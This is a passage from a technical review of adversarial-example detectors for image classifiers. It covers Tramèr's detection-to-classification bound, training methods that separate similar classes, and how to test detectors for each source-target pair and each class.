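Three points weaken this conclusion somewhat. The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any single pixel value, so almost any two photographs are far apart. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the average distance to the nearest training picture with another label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476 on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation is therefore weak evidence of how alike two classes are. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also notes that a picture can be far from other classes by this measure and still be closer to one of them than to its own.

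The measurements also cover only the pictures in each dataset. Pictures outside the dataset could lie much closer to pictures of another class, and Bartoldson and colleagues' human trials suggest that some do. An attack at 8/255 made some CIFAR-10 images stop fitting their original label, even though the nearest picture of another class in the dataset is about seven times as far away.

Restricted ImageNet's nine classes are too broad to show how far apart pictures of different dog breeds are. *OCCAM* (2024) found that pictures from Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes were typically some distance apart too, but it measured distance in several networks' feature spaces, where even a small change in pixels can move a picture a long way. Labels make so little difference to ℓ∞ distance in pixels that pictures of two breeds are probably about as far apart as pictures of a cat and a dog.

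The distance between classes doesn't by itself determine how robust a classifier will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared versions of MNIST in which this distance was the same. Robust accuracy was 91.3% on a smoothed version, but 94.6% and 98.6% on two others.

### What published detectors would imply

Tramèr used the first theorem to check 14 published detectors. If a paper reports 75% robust accuracy with detection at some budget, its detector should yield a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget. He compared this implied accuracy with that of the best classifiers then known. The table shows seven of the detectors, including six from earlier sections.

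| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues' detector | MNIST | ℓ2, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| GAT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| ADA | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
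| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known, often by a wide margin, yet none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. The most likely explanation is that most of the papers tested only attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Stronger attacks later broke several of these defences.

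Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector works. For example, the log-odds test passed, but a stronger adaptive attack exposed flaws in it. The 14 detectors are also not a random sample, since Tramèr chose them partly because their papers gave error rates he could convert. This excluded papers that reported only an AUROC.

Certified methods give a cleaner comparison because a better attack can't overturn their results. A picture counts as robust only if the method proves that no perturbation within the budget can cause a failure. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector had 37% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255. With the budgets doubled to 16/255 and 8/255, the figures were 32% and 33%. The theorems predict roughly this similarity, though the comparison covers only one detector and one classifier.

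### Do the gaps still stand?

Robust classifiers have improved since 2022. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% robust accuracy for a leading CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, and the networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27% to 64%. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked in 2024 reached 73.7%.

Existing networks still fall short of the robust accuracy that some of the largest detection claims imply. The Mahalanobis result implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. A network's robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so even the 73.7% network falls short. The result for NIC, another detector in the survey, from 2019, implies 96% at 2/255. The robust networks in *VanillaBench* label only 82% to 94% of clean pictures correctly, so they would be below 96% even without an attack. A network trained specifically for 2/255 might come closer.

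The ℓ2 gaps are harder to update. ADA's result implies 75% at a budget of 1.45, but the ℓ2 test in *VanillaBench* uses a budget of only 0.5. Kernel density exceeded the best classifier by seven percentage points in 2022, and newer classifiers may have closed that gap. If they have, the detector's result would no longer look implausible, but it would still need testing against a strong attack.

### Does a slow classifier prove anything?

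The classifier in the first theorem could never run in practice. For a 32 by 32 colour picture and a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine settings, so the classifier would have to search up to about 10²⁹³¹ pictures. A critic could argue that nobody should be surprised if a classifier with unlimited computing power beats the best practical ones, and that a detector's good results therefore needn't be suspicious.

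Tramèr replies that a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses its extra computing power only after training. Nobody knows how to use computing power after training to make classifiers robust on natural images. He also cites a proof that, for a simple artificial problem with two bell curves, robust classification needs more data regardless of computing power.

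The experiments by Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on attacked pictures correctly labelled about 93% of attacked training pictures, but only 43.5% of attacked test pictures. A network of the same design that also trained on the test pictures correctly labelled 99.99% of the attacked test pictures. The comparison is unfair, but it shows that a network of ordinary size can learn to label these attacked pictures correctly, and that the first network failed to generalise from its training pictures.

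Computing power does matter for some artificial problems. Other researchers have used cryptography to design tasks where a robust classifier exists but no efficient method can learn it. For such tasks, the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient detector. Tramèr doubts that classifying natural images is such a task, because people can recognise slightly perturbed images, so there must be some efficient way to do it.

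Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that a defence can benefit from computing after the input arrives. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a task where such a defence resists attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. But their task is generative (one input can have many valid answers), and the attacker can submit any input. For image classifiers, they cite tests of several defences that did extra computation on each input, none of which improved on fixed classifiers under adaptive attack.

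In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, an earlier version of this work, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) found that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification, under their definitions. For one generative task, a defender could answer correctly but provably could not detect the attack, so detection isn't always easier.

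The evidence on images favours Tramèr's reply, but it doesn't prove that extra computing power can't help. If a result fails his check, there is good reason to try a stronger attack before believing the result.

### Practical versions and the cost of rejection

Chen and colleagues made the second construction fast enough to use by running PGD to search for a nearby picture with a different label, rather than checking every nearby picture. Their detector rejects the input if PGD finds one. On CIFAR-10, they searched a radius of only about 1.4/255, so that the detector rejected about 5% of the clean pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. Against adaptive attacks at 8/255, its best robust accuracy with detection was 57%, compared with 50% for rejecting low-confidence pictures. At 16/255, the figures were 22% and 15%. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to this version, because PGD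 can miss a nearby picture with a different label.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combined a similar rule with retraining on the incoming test pictures, without their labels. Robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 reached 73.9% at 8/255. The best known accuracy at 4/255 was 79%, which they describe as a theoretical upper bound, and they took some reassurance from staying below it. But a best known accuracy is not a theoretical limit, and the theorem concerns a fixed detector, not one that retrains on each batch.

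Both studies' results depend on how researchers count rejections. Chen and colleagues object that the usual score does not penalize rejecting even the smallest perturbation of a picture that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Yet a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to take over. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier MNIST detector that had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. For 99.3% of test pictures, it rejected at least one perturbation no larger than 0.02.

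They therefore also count it as a failure if the detector rejects a perturbation smaller than αε, where α is between 0 and 1. For two classes, their theorem then requires a classifier that is robust up to (1 + α)ε/2. This is the usual ε/2 when α is 0 and 0.75ε when α is 0.5. When α is 1, it is the full ε, so the option to reject brings no advantage. They prove that no detector can do better on some simple datasets.

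The detector probably rejects clean pictures most often when their class is similar to another. It rejects pictures near a class boundary, and a clean husky is more likely to be near the boundary with "malamute" than a clean cat is to be near the boundary with "truck".

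## Can training move similar classes apart?

Training can move clean pictures of two classes apart, but attacks between those classes may be just as hard to detect afterwards. A better detection score can't beat the total variation bound, which limits every detector that uses a given layer, but retraining might help because it changes the layer itself. Known CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes are far apart in pixels, so different training might keep them from overlapping in the layer.

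Researchers have tried changing the loss, giving attacks their own cluster, tightening the clusters at intermediate layers, and adding a fixed code for each class.

### Equal scores for all the wrong classes

An ordinary classifier minimises the cross-entropy −log F(x)_y, where F(x)_y is the probability it gives to the true class y. This loss ignores how the classifier divides the remaining probability. If it gives a picture 99.5% for cat, the loss is the same whether the other 0.5% goes mostly to dog or is shared equally between dog and truck. Pang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with the reverse cross-entropy

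−(1/(L − 1)) Σ log F(x)_j,

summed over the wrong classes j, where L is the number of classes. A network minimises this loss by giving the true class almost no probability and dividing the rest equally among the wrong ones. After training, Pang and colleagues reverse the sign of every logit, so that the true class gets the highest score. If the trained network gives a cat picture logits of −6 for cat and 0 for both dog and truck, reversing the signs gives 99.5% for cat and about 0.25% for each of the others.

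A network normally gives higher scores to classes that resemble the true one, so a clean cat picture would score higher for dog than for truck. Reverse cross-entropy penalises that difference.

It also changes the shape of the last hidden layer. With three classes and two activations, each class has a wedge-shaped region, and the points where its two wrong classes tie form a line through the wedge. The three lines meet where all the classes tie. Training pulls clean cat pictures towards the cat line. An attack that takes the shortest route to the dog boundary moves the picture off this line, so the scores of the wrong classes become uneven and a detector can flag them. To get past the detector, the altered picture has to end up near the dog line, and the closest point on that line is where all the classes tie. With L classes, the classifier's confidence there is only 1/L, or 10% for ten classes.

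Suppose ten classes have equally spaced directions and a clean cat is 1 unit from the tie point. The cat is then about 0.75 units from the dog boundary and 1.49 units from the corresponding position on the dog line. An attacker who wants a confident, normal-looking "dog" has to move the representation twice as far as one who only wants the label. This makes the attack harder, but a strong attack may still succeed.

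Pang and colleagues used the kernel density detector on a 32-layer network. The table gives its AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| BIM | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 0.754 | 0.918 |
| JSMA | 0.858 | 0.954 |
| BIM aimed at the least likely class | 0.842 | 0.939 |

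The gain in the last row is little evidence about similar classes, because the class to which a network gives the lowest probability for an image of a cat is probably something like a truck.

An adaptive attack got around most of the improvement. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, nearly all the altered pictures had a higher density than half of the training pictures. With reverse cross-entropy, 88% still did, although the root-mean-square change per pixel value had to rise from 1.26 to 3.89 steps out of 255. Pang and colleagues describe the noise as visible, but an attack that changes every pixel value by the full budget of 8/255 has a root-mean-square change of 8 steps. The method held up better on MNIST, where only 23% of the altered digits had a higher density than half of the training digits.

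### A separate cluster for attacks

Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, focused on the overlap between the representations of clean and adversarial images. They trained a network to gather the representations of each MNIST digit around a fixed centre, then attacked it. Adversarial images aimed at the same target class gathered near that class's centre, even though they came from nine different source classes. Plots of an ordinary classifier and three existing detectors, including LID, showed similar overlap.

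Joe and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of existing detectors. It defeats any detector that relies on distance from the class centre in that layer, but other layers may still contain evidence of the attack.

One approach is to train the network to map attacks away from the classes. It divides the network's output into one block of activations per class. Each class's centre has the value M throughout its own block and 0 everywhere else, and the origin is the centre for attacks. With one activation per block and M = 10, each class centre is 10 from the origin and 14.1 from every other class centre, so the cat centre is as far from the dog centre as from the truck centre.

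Each round of training has three steps:

1. Alter the training pictures to move their representations towards a wrong class.
2. Assign an altered picture to the attack cluster if it gets within the wrong class's detection threshold, and to its true class if it doesn't.
3. Update the network to bring all the pictures, clean and altered, closer to their assigned centres.

The finished detector gives an input the label of the class whose centre is nearest, and flags the input if it is farther from that centre than 99% of clean pictures of the class.

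The table shows undetected rates for adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false positive rate. The rates cover only pictures that the system labelled correctly and accepted before the attack. The budgets of 0.03 and 0.06 are roughly 8/255 and 15/255. TRADES is a standard way of training a classifier to resist attacks, and here the detector rejects the classifier's low-confidence predictions.

| Method | Targeted, 0.03 | Untargeted, 0.03 | Targeted, 0.06 | Untargeted, 0.06 |
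|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 96% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 98% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Training on attacks, no attack cluster | 28% | 55% | 62% | 89% |
| Training on attacks, with attack cluster | 19% | 40% | 32% | 61% |
| TRADES | 11% | 40% | 49% | 82% |

The third and fourth rows isolate the effect of the attack cluster, because the version without it assigns every altered picture to its true class. The cluster helps, especially at the larger budget, which neither version saw in training. But the version without it already achieves most of the improvement over the older detectors. At the smaller budget, TRADES, which has no attack cluster, does at least as well.

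The cluster can also make detection worse. On MNIST, at a 5% false positive rate, the Carlini–Wagner attack went undetected 43% of the time with the cluster and 11% without it. The researchers had trained on ℓ∞ attacks, while this attack had an ℓ2 budget.

More recent work also suggests that training on attacks matters most. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) left an ordinary classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the true class of altered pictures. Their detector flags an input if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it caught 39% of successful adaptive targeted attacks at a 5% false positive rate. A simplified Mahalanobis detector caught none when the attack was aimed directly at it.

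When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left altered pictures out of the verifier's training, the share of successful attacks that evaded it rose from 54% to 99.8%. When they made the altered training pictures resemble the target class in the classifier's activations, the verifier became more accurate on clean pictures, but the detector's AUROC fell from 0.832 to 0.791. Even the better detector missed about 95% of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3, a type it had not trained on.

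### Tighter clusters at intermediate layers

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes U-CAN, which leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and trains without adversarial images. U-CAN attaches a small auxiliary network to each of several layers. Each network compresses its layer's activations into a short vector, rescales the vector to length 1 and learns a centre for every class.

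The auxiliary networks use ArcFace, a loss from face recognition. Let θ_y be the angle between a picture's vector and the centre of its true class, and θ_j the angle to the centre of another class j. The loss is the negative logarithm of

exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) / [exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s cos θ_j)],

where the sum is over the wrong classes, s is a scale factor and m is a margin added to the true angle. Suppose a cat picture is 40 degrees from the cat centre and 60 degrees from the dog centre. It is already closer to the right centre, but with a margin of 29 degrees the loss treats it as 69 degrees away. Training therefore keeps pushing until the picture is well clear of "dog". This pressure is strongest for pictures that are close to a wrong class, so it should act mostly on similar classes.

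Other detectors can use the new vectors in place of the original activations. Mizrahi and colleagues tried this with two, DKNN and DNR. DKNN compares an input with its nearest neighbours at several layers, and DNR trains support vector machines on several layers and combines their outputs. The table gives average F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at 8/255 over three datasets and three networks. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, and feature squeezing checks whether simplifying the picture changes the prediction.

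| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKNN | 72.8% | 86.4% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| DKNN with U-CAN | 76.9% | 91.7% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| DNR | 68.9% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| DNR with U-CAN | 79.7% | 95.1% | 88.3% | 85.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 84.4% | 90.9% | 70.5% | 69.0% |

U-CAN's new vectors helped DNR where it was failing but hurt it where it was working well, which the averages don't show. A detector that flags every picture gets an F1 of 66.7% when half the pictures are altered. Plain DNR hardly worked in six of the nine combinations of dataset and network, scoring between 66% and 73% on every attack, and U-CAN raised nearly all of these scores. In the other three combinations, plain DNR scored 97% to 99% on PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, and U-CAN lowered every one of those scores, in one case from 98.0% to 81.5%.

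The scores also overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 separately for each attack, dataset and network, whereas an operator doesn't know which attack to expect. The researchers report no adaptive attack on the detectors.

### A code for each class

KoALA+ is a variant of KoALA, Li and Shoukry's detector, which flags an input when two distance measures give different nearest classes. Their theorem requires a large gap between prototypes, so KoALA+ creates one by adding k coordinates to each prototype as a code for its class. They then freeze the network, train an extra output to predict the code from the picture, and add a check based on cosine similarity.

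With ten added coordinates for CIFAR-10, each class's code has a 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere, so all pairs of codes are equally different. With fewer coordinates, the codes are the class numbers in binary, and some pairs differ less than others. In the usual CIFAR-10 order, automobile is class 1 (0001) and truck is class 9 (1001), so these two similar classes would differ in only one added coordinate. Ten coordinates gave the best balance between detection and clean accuracy in Li and Shoukry's tests.

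On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, recall rose from 81% for KoALA to 97% for KoALA+. But this recall also counts attacked pictures that still get the correct label. Li and Shoukry's stricter detection rate, which counts only alarms, rose from 64% to 71% on PGD.

The two measures are useful for different purposes. If all the figures had come from the same 100 attacked pictures, KoALA+ would have flagged 71, labelled 26 correctly and accepted 3 with a wrong label. KoALA would have flagged 64, labelled 17 correctly and accepted 19 with a wrong label. The user would be much safer with KoALA+, but more than half of the improvement (9 of the 16 fewer wrong labels) would come from attacks that no longer changed the label.

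Even this comparison is rough, because the paper's tables don't fully agree. KoALA+'s precision of 96% and recall of 97% imply that it flagged or mislabelled about 4% of clean pictures, but another table gives its clean accuracy as 87%, which implies 13%. At that error rate, its precision would be about 88%.

On Tiny-ImageNet, KoALA+ has a recall of 88% in the results table, only slightly above KoALA's 85%. The higher recall of 94% in the abstract is for the version of KoALA that adds cosine similarity but no class code.

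### Does the separation survive an attack?

All four methods depend on a larger gap between classes, or between clean and altered pictures, being harder for an attack to cross. But the network computes every representation from the picture, which the attacker controls. An alteration that removes the evidence for "cat" and adds evidence for "dog" may also change the predicted code from the cat code to the dog code.

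A larger distance between prototypes is therefore not enough. The simple guarantee from earlier requires D > 2r + m, where D is the distance between prototypes, r is the radius that the detector accepts and m is the farthest an attack can move the representation. Multiplying every activation by 10 makes the prototypes ten times as far apart but also multiplies r and m by 10, so the guarantee covers the same attacks. Training helps only if it increases D by a larger factor than 2r + m.

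This problem especially affects the code in KoALA+, because the code is computed from the frozen network's activations and can't contain evidence that they lack. The code may still make existing evidence easier to use. U-CAN has the same restriction, but it also uses earlier layers, where altered pictures often still resemble their source class. Reverse cross-entropy and Joe and colleagues' method both change the whole network, so they could preserve evidence that ordinary training discards.

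Su and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that separating classes is not enough. Targeted attacks still succeeded on their ordinary networks, even though the clusters were as far apart as possible. Networks trained on attacked pictures formed the same widely spaced clusters, but in these networks the attacked training pictures stayed close to the mean of their true class.

Robustness doesn't require such clusters either. Networks trained with TRADES also learned to resist attacks, but their classes did not collapse into tight, evenly spaced clusters. The robust networks were all trained on altered pictures, and such training also accounted for most of the difference for Joe and colleagues and for the verifier. On test pictures, however, the clusters were even looser in the robust networks than in the ordinary ones.

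### The cost in clean accuracy

Reverse cross-entropy barely changed the error rate on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the rate went from 7.13% to 7.02% with a 32-layer network and from 6.49% to 6.60% with a 56-layer one. U-CAN doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so its drawbacks are false alarms and training time. Mizrahi and colleagues trained the auxiliary networks for up to 1,500 passes through the data and list the slow training as a limitation.

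Joe and colleagues' network labelled 84% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 98% for their ordinary network. The version without an attack cluster reached 87%, so most of the loss came from training on attacks. KoALA+ reached 87%, compared with 95% for the original network, though inconsistent tables make the size of this drop uncertain. Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoided this loss of accuracy by keeping the original classifier, which was about 93% accurate, and using the less accurate verifier only to decide what to reject. They still rejected about 5.5% of clean pictures.

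None of these papers shows which classes this training harms. It probably harms similar classes the most, since a network that has to keep cats and dogs far apart will have the most trouble with pictures that could be either.

### Are the gains larger for similar classes?

No one has shown that moving similar classes apart in training makes attacks between them easier to detect. The results are all averages over many pairs of classes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, for example, balanced the target classes in their test but did not report results by pair. Peng and colleagues reduced prototype collisions, including some between similar classes such as leopards and tigers, but they didn't test attacks. Mizrahi and colleagues think U-CAN may separate even closely related classes, but they leave attacks on the nearest class for future work. Their 45 species of mammals would have been well suited to testing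 such attacks.

Joe and colleagues' results hint that similar classes remain a weak point. At the smaller budget, untargeted attacks, which often end in a similar class, evaded their detector about twice as often as targeted ones (40% compared with 19%). Without the attack cluster, the rates were 55% and 28%, so the cluster seems to have reduced both rates by about the same proportion. The evidence is weak because the easiest class to reach from a particular picture isn't always one that looks similar.

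## How should a detector be tested for its weakest pairs of classes?

Testers should measure recall separately for each pair of source and target classes, because an average over random targets can look good even when the detector barely works on the pairs an attacker would choose. Here is an example with invented numbers. A classifier has ten classes, so an attacker who starts with a picture of a cat can aim for nine others. The detector catches 98% of the altered cats for seven of these targets, but only 40% for dog and deer, which look more like cats. A tester who picks targets at random will measure a recall of about 85%:

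(7 × 98% + 2 × 40%) / 9 = 85.1%.

If an attacker always aims for dog or deer, the detector's recall is only 40%. Averaging over more classes can hide this weakness even further. If the classifier had 100 classes and the detector caught 98% of altered cats for all the other targets, average recall would rise to 96.8%, but recall for dog and deer would still be 40%.

An attacker who can try both targets on the same picture may do even better. If the detector's mistakes on the two targets were independent, it would catch both versions of only 16% of the cats. Its mistakes probably overlap, so the true figure should be between 16% and 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a defence as having failed on a picture if any of the attacks works on it. They mean different attack methods, but the same rule makes sense for different targets. They also note that targeting each wrong class in turn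 sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack.

### Choosing the pairs

With ten classes, a tester can attack all 90 pairs. ImageNet has 999,000 pairs, so the tester needs a measure of similarity to decide which ones to try. There are three obvious candidates:

- **Confusion rates** count how often the classifier gives clean pictures of one class the label of another. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* supports this choice. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) presents a detector called Argos, which does poorly when even an ordinary classifier struggles to separate clean pictures of the two classes. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so most of its confusion rates will be zero.
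- **Prototype distance** gives a number for every pair. It depends on the layer, and it ignores how widely each class spreads around its prototype.
- **CLIP or WordNet similarity** doesn't depend on the classifier under test. If it uses only class names, as in Filus and Cruz-Duarte's experiments, it may miss classes that look alike but have unrelated names.

The tester should choose the similarity measure before running any attacks. Otherwise they could try several and report the one that makes the detector look best. On ImageNet, taking the five most similar targets for each class would give 5,000 pairs. Testing another 5,000 random pairs would show how much worse the detector does on similar classes, and might reveal weak pairs that the measure missed.

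Each pair also needs enough attacks. A measured recall of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 attacks, but about 29 points with 11.

Small samples also make the worst pair look worse than it is. Suppose the true recall is 85% for all 90 pairs. By chance, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 55% with 11 attacks per pair and about 76% with 100. To avoid this bias, the tester can use half of the pictures to find the worst pair and the other half to measure its recall.

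### What to report for each pair

Qin and colleagues plotted how often attacks succeeded for each pair of classes, but a detector test should also report the recall and the undetected rate. The table shows a possible report, again with invented numbers. Recall here includes only attacks that got the target label.

| Source and target | Attacks that got the target label | Recall | Undetected rate | False positive rate for the target label |
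|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat to dog | 100% | 40% | 60% | 5% |
| Cat to truck | 95% | 98% | 1.9% | 5% |
| Bird to airplane | 50% | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The undetected rate for bird-to-airplane attacks is fairly low, mostly because half of them failed to change the label. A stronger attack could double that rate without evading the detector any more often.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how the rejection threshold affects clean accuracy when testing a defence that rejects inputs. A separate curve for each target label would show, for example, how many clean dog images the detector has to reject to catch a given share of the cat images altered to be classified as dogs.

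The attacks should also be adaptive, meaning designed to evade the detector. Many detectors that worked against attackers unaware of them have failed against adaptive ones, and the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) notes that well-crafted attacks can defeat detection methods. Even with an adaptive attack, the measured recall is only an upper limit, because someone may later find a better attack.

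A tester can check whether the attack was strong enough by raising the perturbation budget. Once the budget is large enough to replace a picture of a cat with a real picture of a dog, recall against the best attack should fall to about the false positive rate. If the measured recall stays high, the attack is too weak. The tester can also use Tramèr's comparison with robust classifiers at half the budget to spot an implausibly good result for a single pair.

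### Do the altered pictures still show the source class?

Some of the undetected cat pictures may have been changed so much that they look like dogs. The tester can check by showing them to people. If people still see a cat in 70% of the undetected pictures in the cat-to-dog row, then 42% of all attempts in that row fooled both the classifier and the detector without changing what the picture shows.

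*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) used a format that would suit this test, although it studied a different problem. Its pictures were changed so much that people no longer recognise them, but the classifier still labels them correctly. Participants saw one picture at a time and chose one of the ten class names or "cannot tell". Without the "cannot tell" option, someone who had no idea would still guess correctly 10% of the time. No participant saw two versions of the same picture, and Borji mixed in clean pictures to check that people were paying attention.

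In a pilot, five participants correctly identified only 85% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures. So if people don't recognize 15% of altered cats as cats, the attack may not be the cause. A pairwise test therefore needs clean pictures of both classes for comparison. Similar classes make this harder, since many people can't tell a husky from a malamute even in clean pictures. The tester would have to find people who know the breeds or give participants labelled examples.

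Borji also showed people pictures with random noise of the same ℓ2 size as the attack. This comparison helps show whether people struggle because of the pattern the attack adds or because the picture is harder to see, but the pilot was too small to separate these explanations.

### False positives for each class

An average false positive rate can be as misleading as average recall. Suppose a detector uses one threshold for all ten classes and flags 5% of clean pictures overall. It could be flagging 2.5% of the pictures in eight classes and 15% of the cats and dogs. Detectors often score ambiguous clean pictures as suspicious, so classes that resemble each other may get most of the false alarms.

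The tester could instead set a separate threshold for each label, so that the detector flags 5% of the clean pictures with that label. This flags fewer clean pictures of cats and dogs, but it misses more attacks. For example, suppose the scores of clean and altered pictures labelled "dog" follow two bell curves of the same width, and the detector catches 40% of the altered ones while flagging 15% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold until it flags only 5% of the clean pictures would cut recall to about 19%. Recall under a shared threshold can therefore overstate how well a detector works on similar classes at the intended false positive rate.

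Separate thresholds also need enough clean pictures for each label. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far set each threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean pictures that the classifier gave that label. For labels with fewer than 20 such pictures, they use a threshold based on all the classes. That minimum is very low, because under Yun and colleagues' calibration rule, the threshold for 20 pictures and a 5% target is the highest of the 20 scores, and there is a 12% chance that the true false positive rate is above 10%. With 750 pictures, roughly what Vashagh and Razavi-Far had for each CIFAR-10 class, the true rate will usually be between about 3.4% and 6.5%. A 1% target requires at least 99 clean pictures per label under the same rule, so ImageNet's 50 validation pictures per class wouldn't be enough.

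Mislabelled clean pictures can also make a detector miss attacks. Suppose 10% of the clean pictures labelled "malamute" are really huskies, and all of them score higher than the real malamutes. A threshold at the 95th percentile then falls in the middle of the huskies' scores, so the detector accepts half of them. An altered husky with a similar score would pass too. Testers can reveal this problem by reporting alarms separately for correctly and incorrectly labelled clean pictures.

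The threshold must also come from pictures that the tester didn't use to build the detector. In July 2026, Borji reported testing a version of the Mahalanobis detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class. Borji had set the threshold using the same clean pictures used to fit the matrices. The detector seemed to flag every altered picture, even under an adaptive attack, but it also flagged 77% of new clean pictures.

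Borji then reset the threshold using new clean pictures, which brought the false positive rate down to 4%. The detector still caught 95% of the altered pictures when the attack wasn't designed to evade it, but none when the attack was adaptive. The separate covariance matrices had probably fit the original pictures so closely that most new ones looked unusual. The attacks were untargeted, and the detector had separate matrices rather than separate thresholds, but the same mistake could easily happen with class-specific thresholds, especially when a class has few pictures and it is tempting to use them twice.

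### GraphRectify: moving a detector to another network

Three papers from 2026 tested detectors against adaptive attacks in many settings, but none reports results for each pair of source and target classes.

When an operator replaces a classifier, a detector that uses the old network's activations may stop working, because the new network represents pictures differently. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) adapts the detector to the new network instead of training another one from scratch.

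The detector takes activations from four stages of the network and compresses each set into a list of 128 numbers. It calculates how similar the lists are, and uses the lists and their similarities to estimate the probability that the picture is adversarial. When the network changes, this last part of the detector stays the same. Training adjusts only the compression steps and a small correction, which uses the old network's activations for the same picture as a guide. The operator therefore has to keep running both networks.

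The experiments covered CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, which has ten classes of photographs and relatively few labelled examples. They combined the three datasets with three changes of network, five amounts of training data, five versions of the detector, four adaptive attacks and three random seeds, giving 2,700 results. The attacks had a budget of 8/255. The table gives averages for three of the detector versions.

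| Detector | AUROC | Inputs correctly classified as clean or adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector without retraining | 0.299 | 42.5% |
| New detector trained from scratch | 0.840 | 66.5% |
| GraphRectify | 0.877 | 70.8% |

GraphRectify helped most on SVHN, where its AUROC was 0.938, compared with 0.819 for training from scratch. With only 1% of the training data for the new network, training from scratch did slightly better on average, at 0.789 compared with 0.764.

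GraphRectify classified a smaller share of inputs correctly than its AUROC might suggest. All the detectors used a fixed threshold of 0.5, which probably didn't suit every network. If so, an operator would need to recalibrate the detector each time the network changed.

The paper breaks its results down by dataset, change of network, attack and amount of training data. The attacks were untargeted, so the experimenters didn't choose the target classes. They could have recorded which wrong label each picture received, but this would probably have given many examples for the easiest pairs and very few for the rest.

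### Signature-guided training: equal numbers for each target

*Learning to Verify*, from November 2026, uses targeted attacks. To train the verifier that checks the classifier's label, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 of the classifier's activations for each class, choosing those that best separate real members of the class from pictures altered to get its label. The pattern of these activations on clean pictures is the class's signature. The signatures help make difficult training examples for the verifier, but the finished detector doesn't need them.

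For each attack, the test used 1,000 altered pictures that had fooled the classifier, 100 for each of the ten target classes. The researchers repeated the test with three random seeds and attacked four other detectors directly for comparison. The table shows the share of successful attacks that got past each detector at a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Verifier, three attacks | Four other detectors, one attack |
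|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57–58% | 98–100% |
| SVHN | 56–57% | 97–99% |
| STL-10 | 51% | almost 100% |

The verifier was clearly better than the other detectors, but it still missed more than half of the attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, nearly all attacks got past it on CIFAR-10 and almost as many did on SVHN, but only 38% did on STL-10.

The paper reports only average recall, although its 100 attacks per target class were enough to report recall for each target with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reporting recall for each source-target pair would have required a larger test, because 1,000 attacks spread over 90 pairs is only about 11 per pair, and 100 per pair would take 9,000 successful attacks. The paper also gives only an overall false positive rate, between 5.1% and 5.6% depending on the dataset, so it doesn't show how well each class's threshold worked.

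### USAD: testing a batch of pictures

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) tests a batch of incoming pictures together by comparing it with a reference set of clean pictures. It checks whether the batch's activations are more or less spread out than usual, and whether adding random noise to each picture changes its activations in an unusual way. It then combines the two differences into one score.

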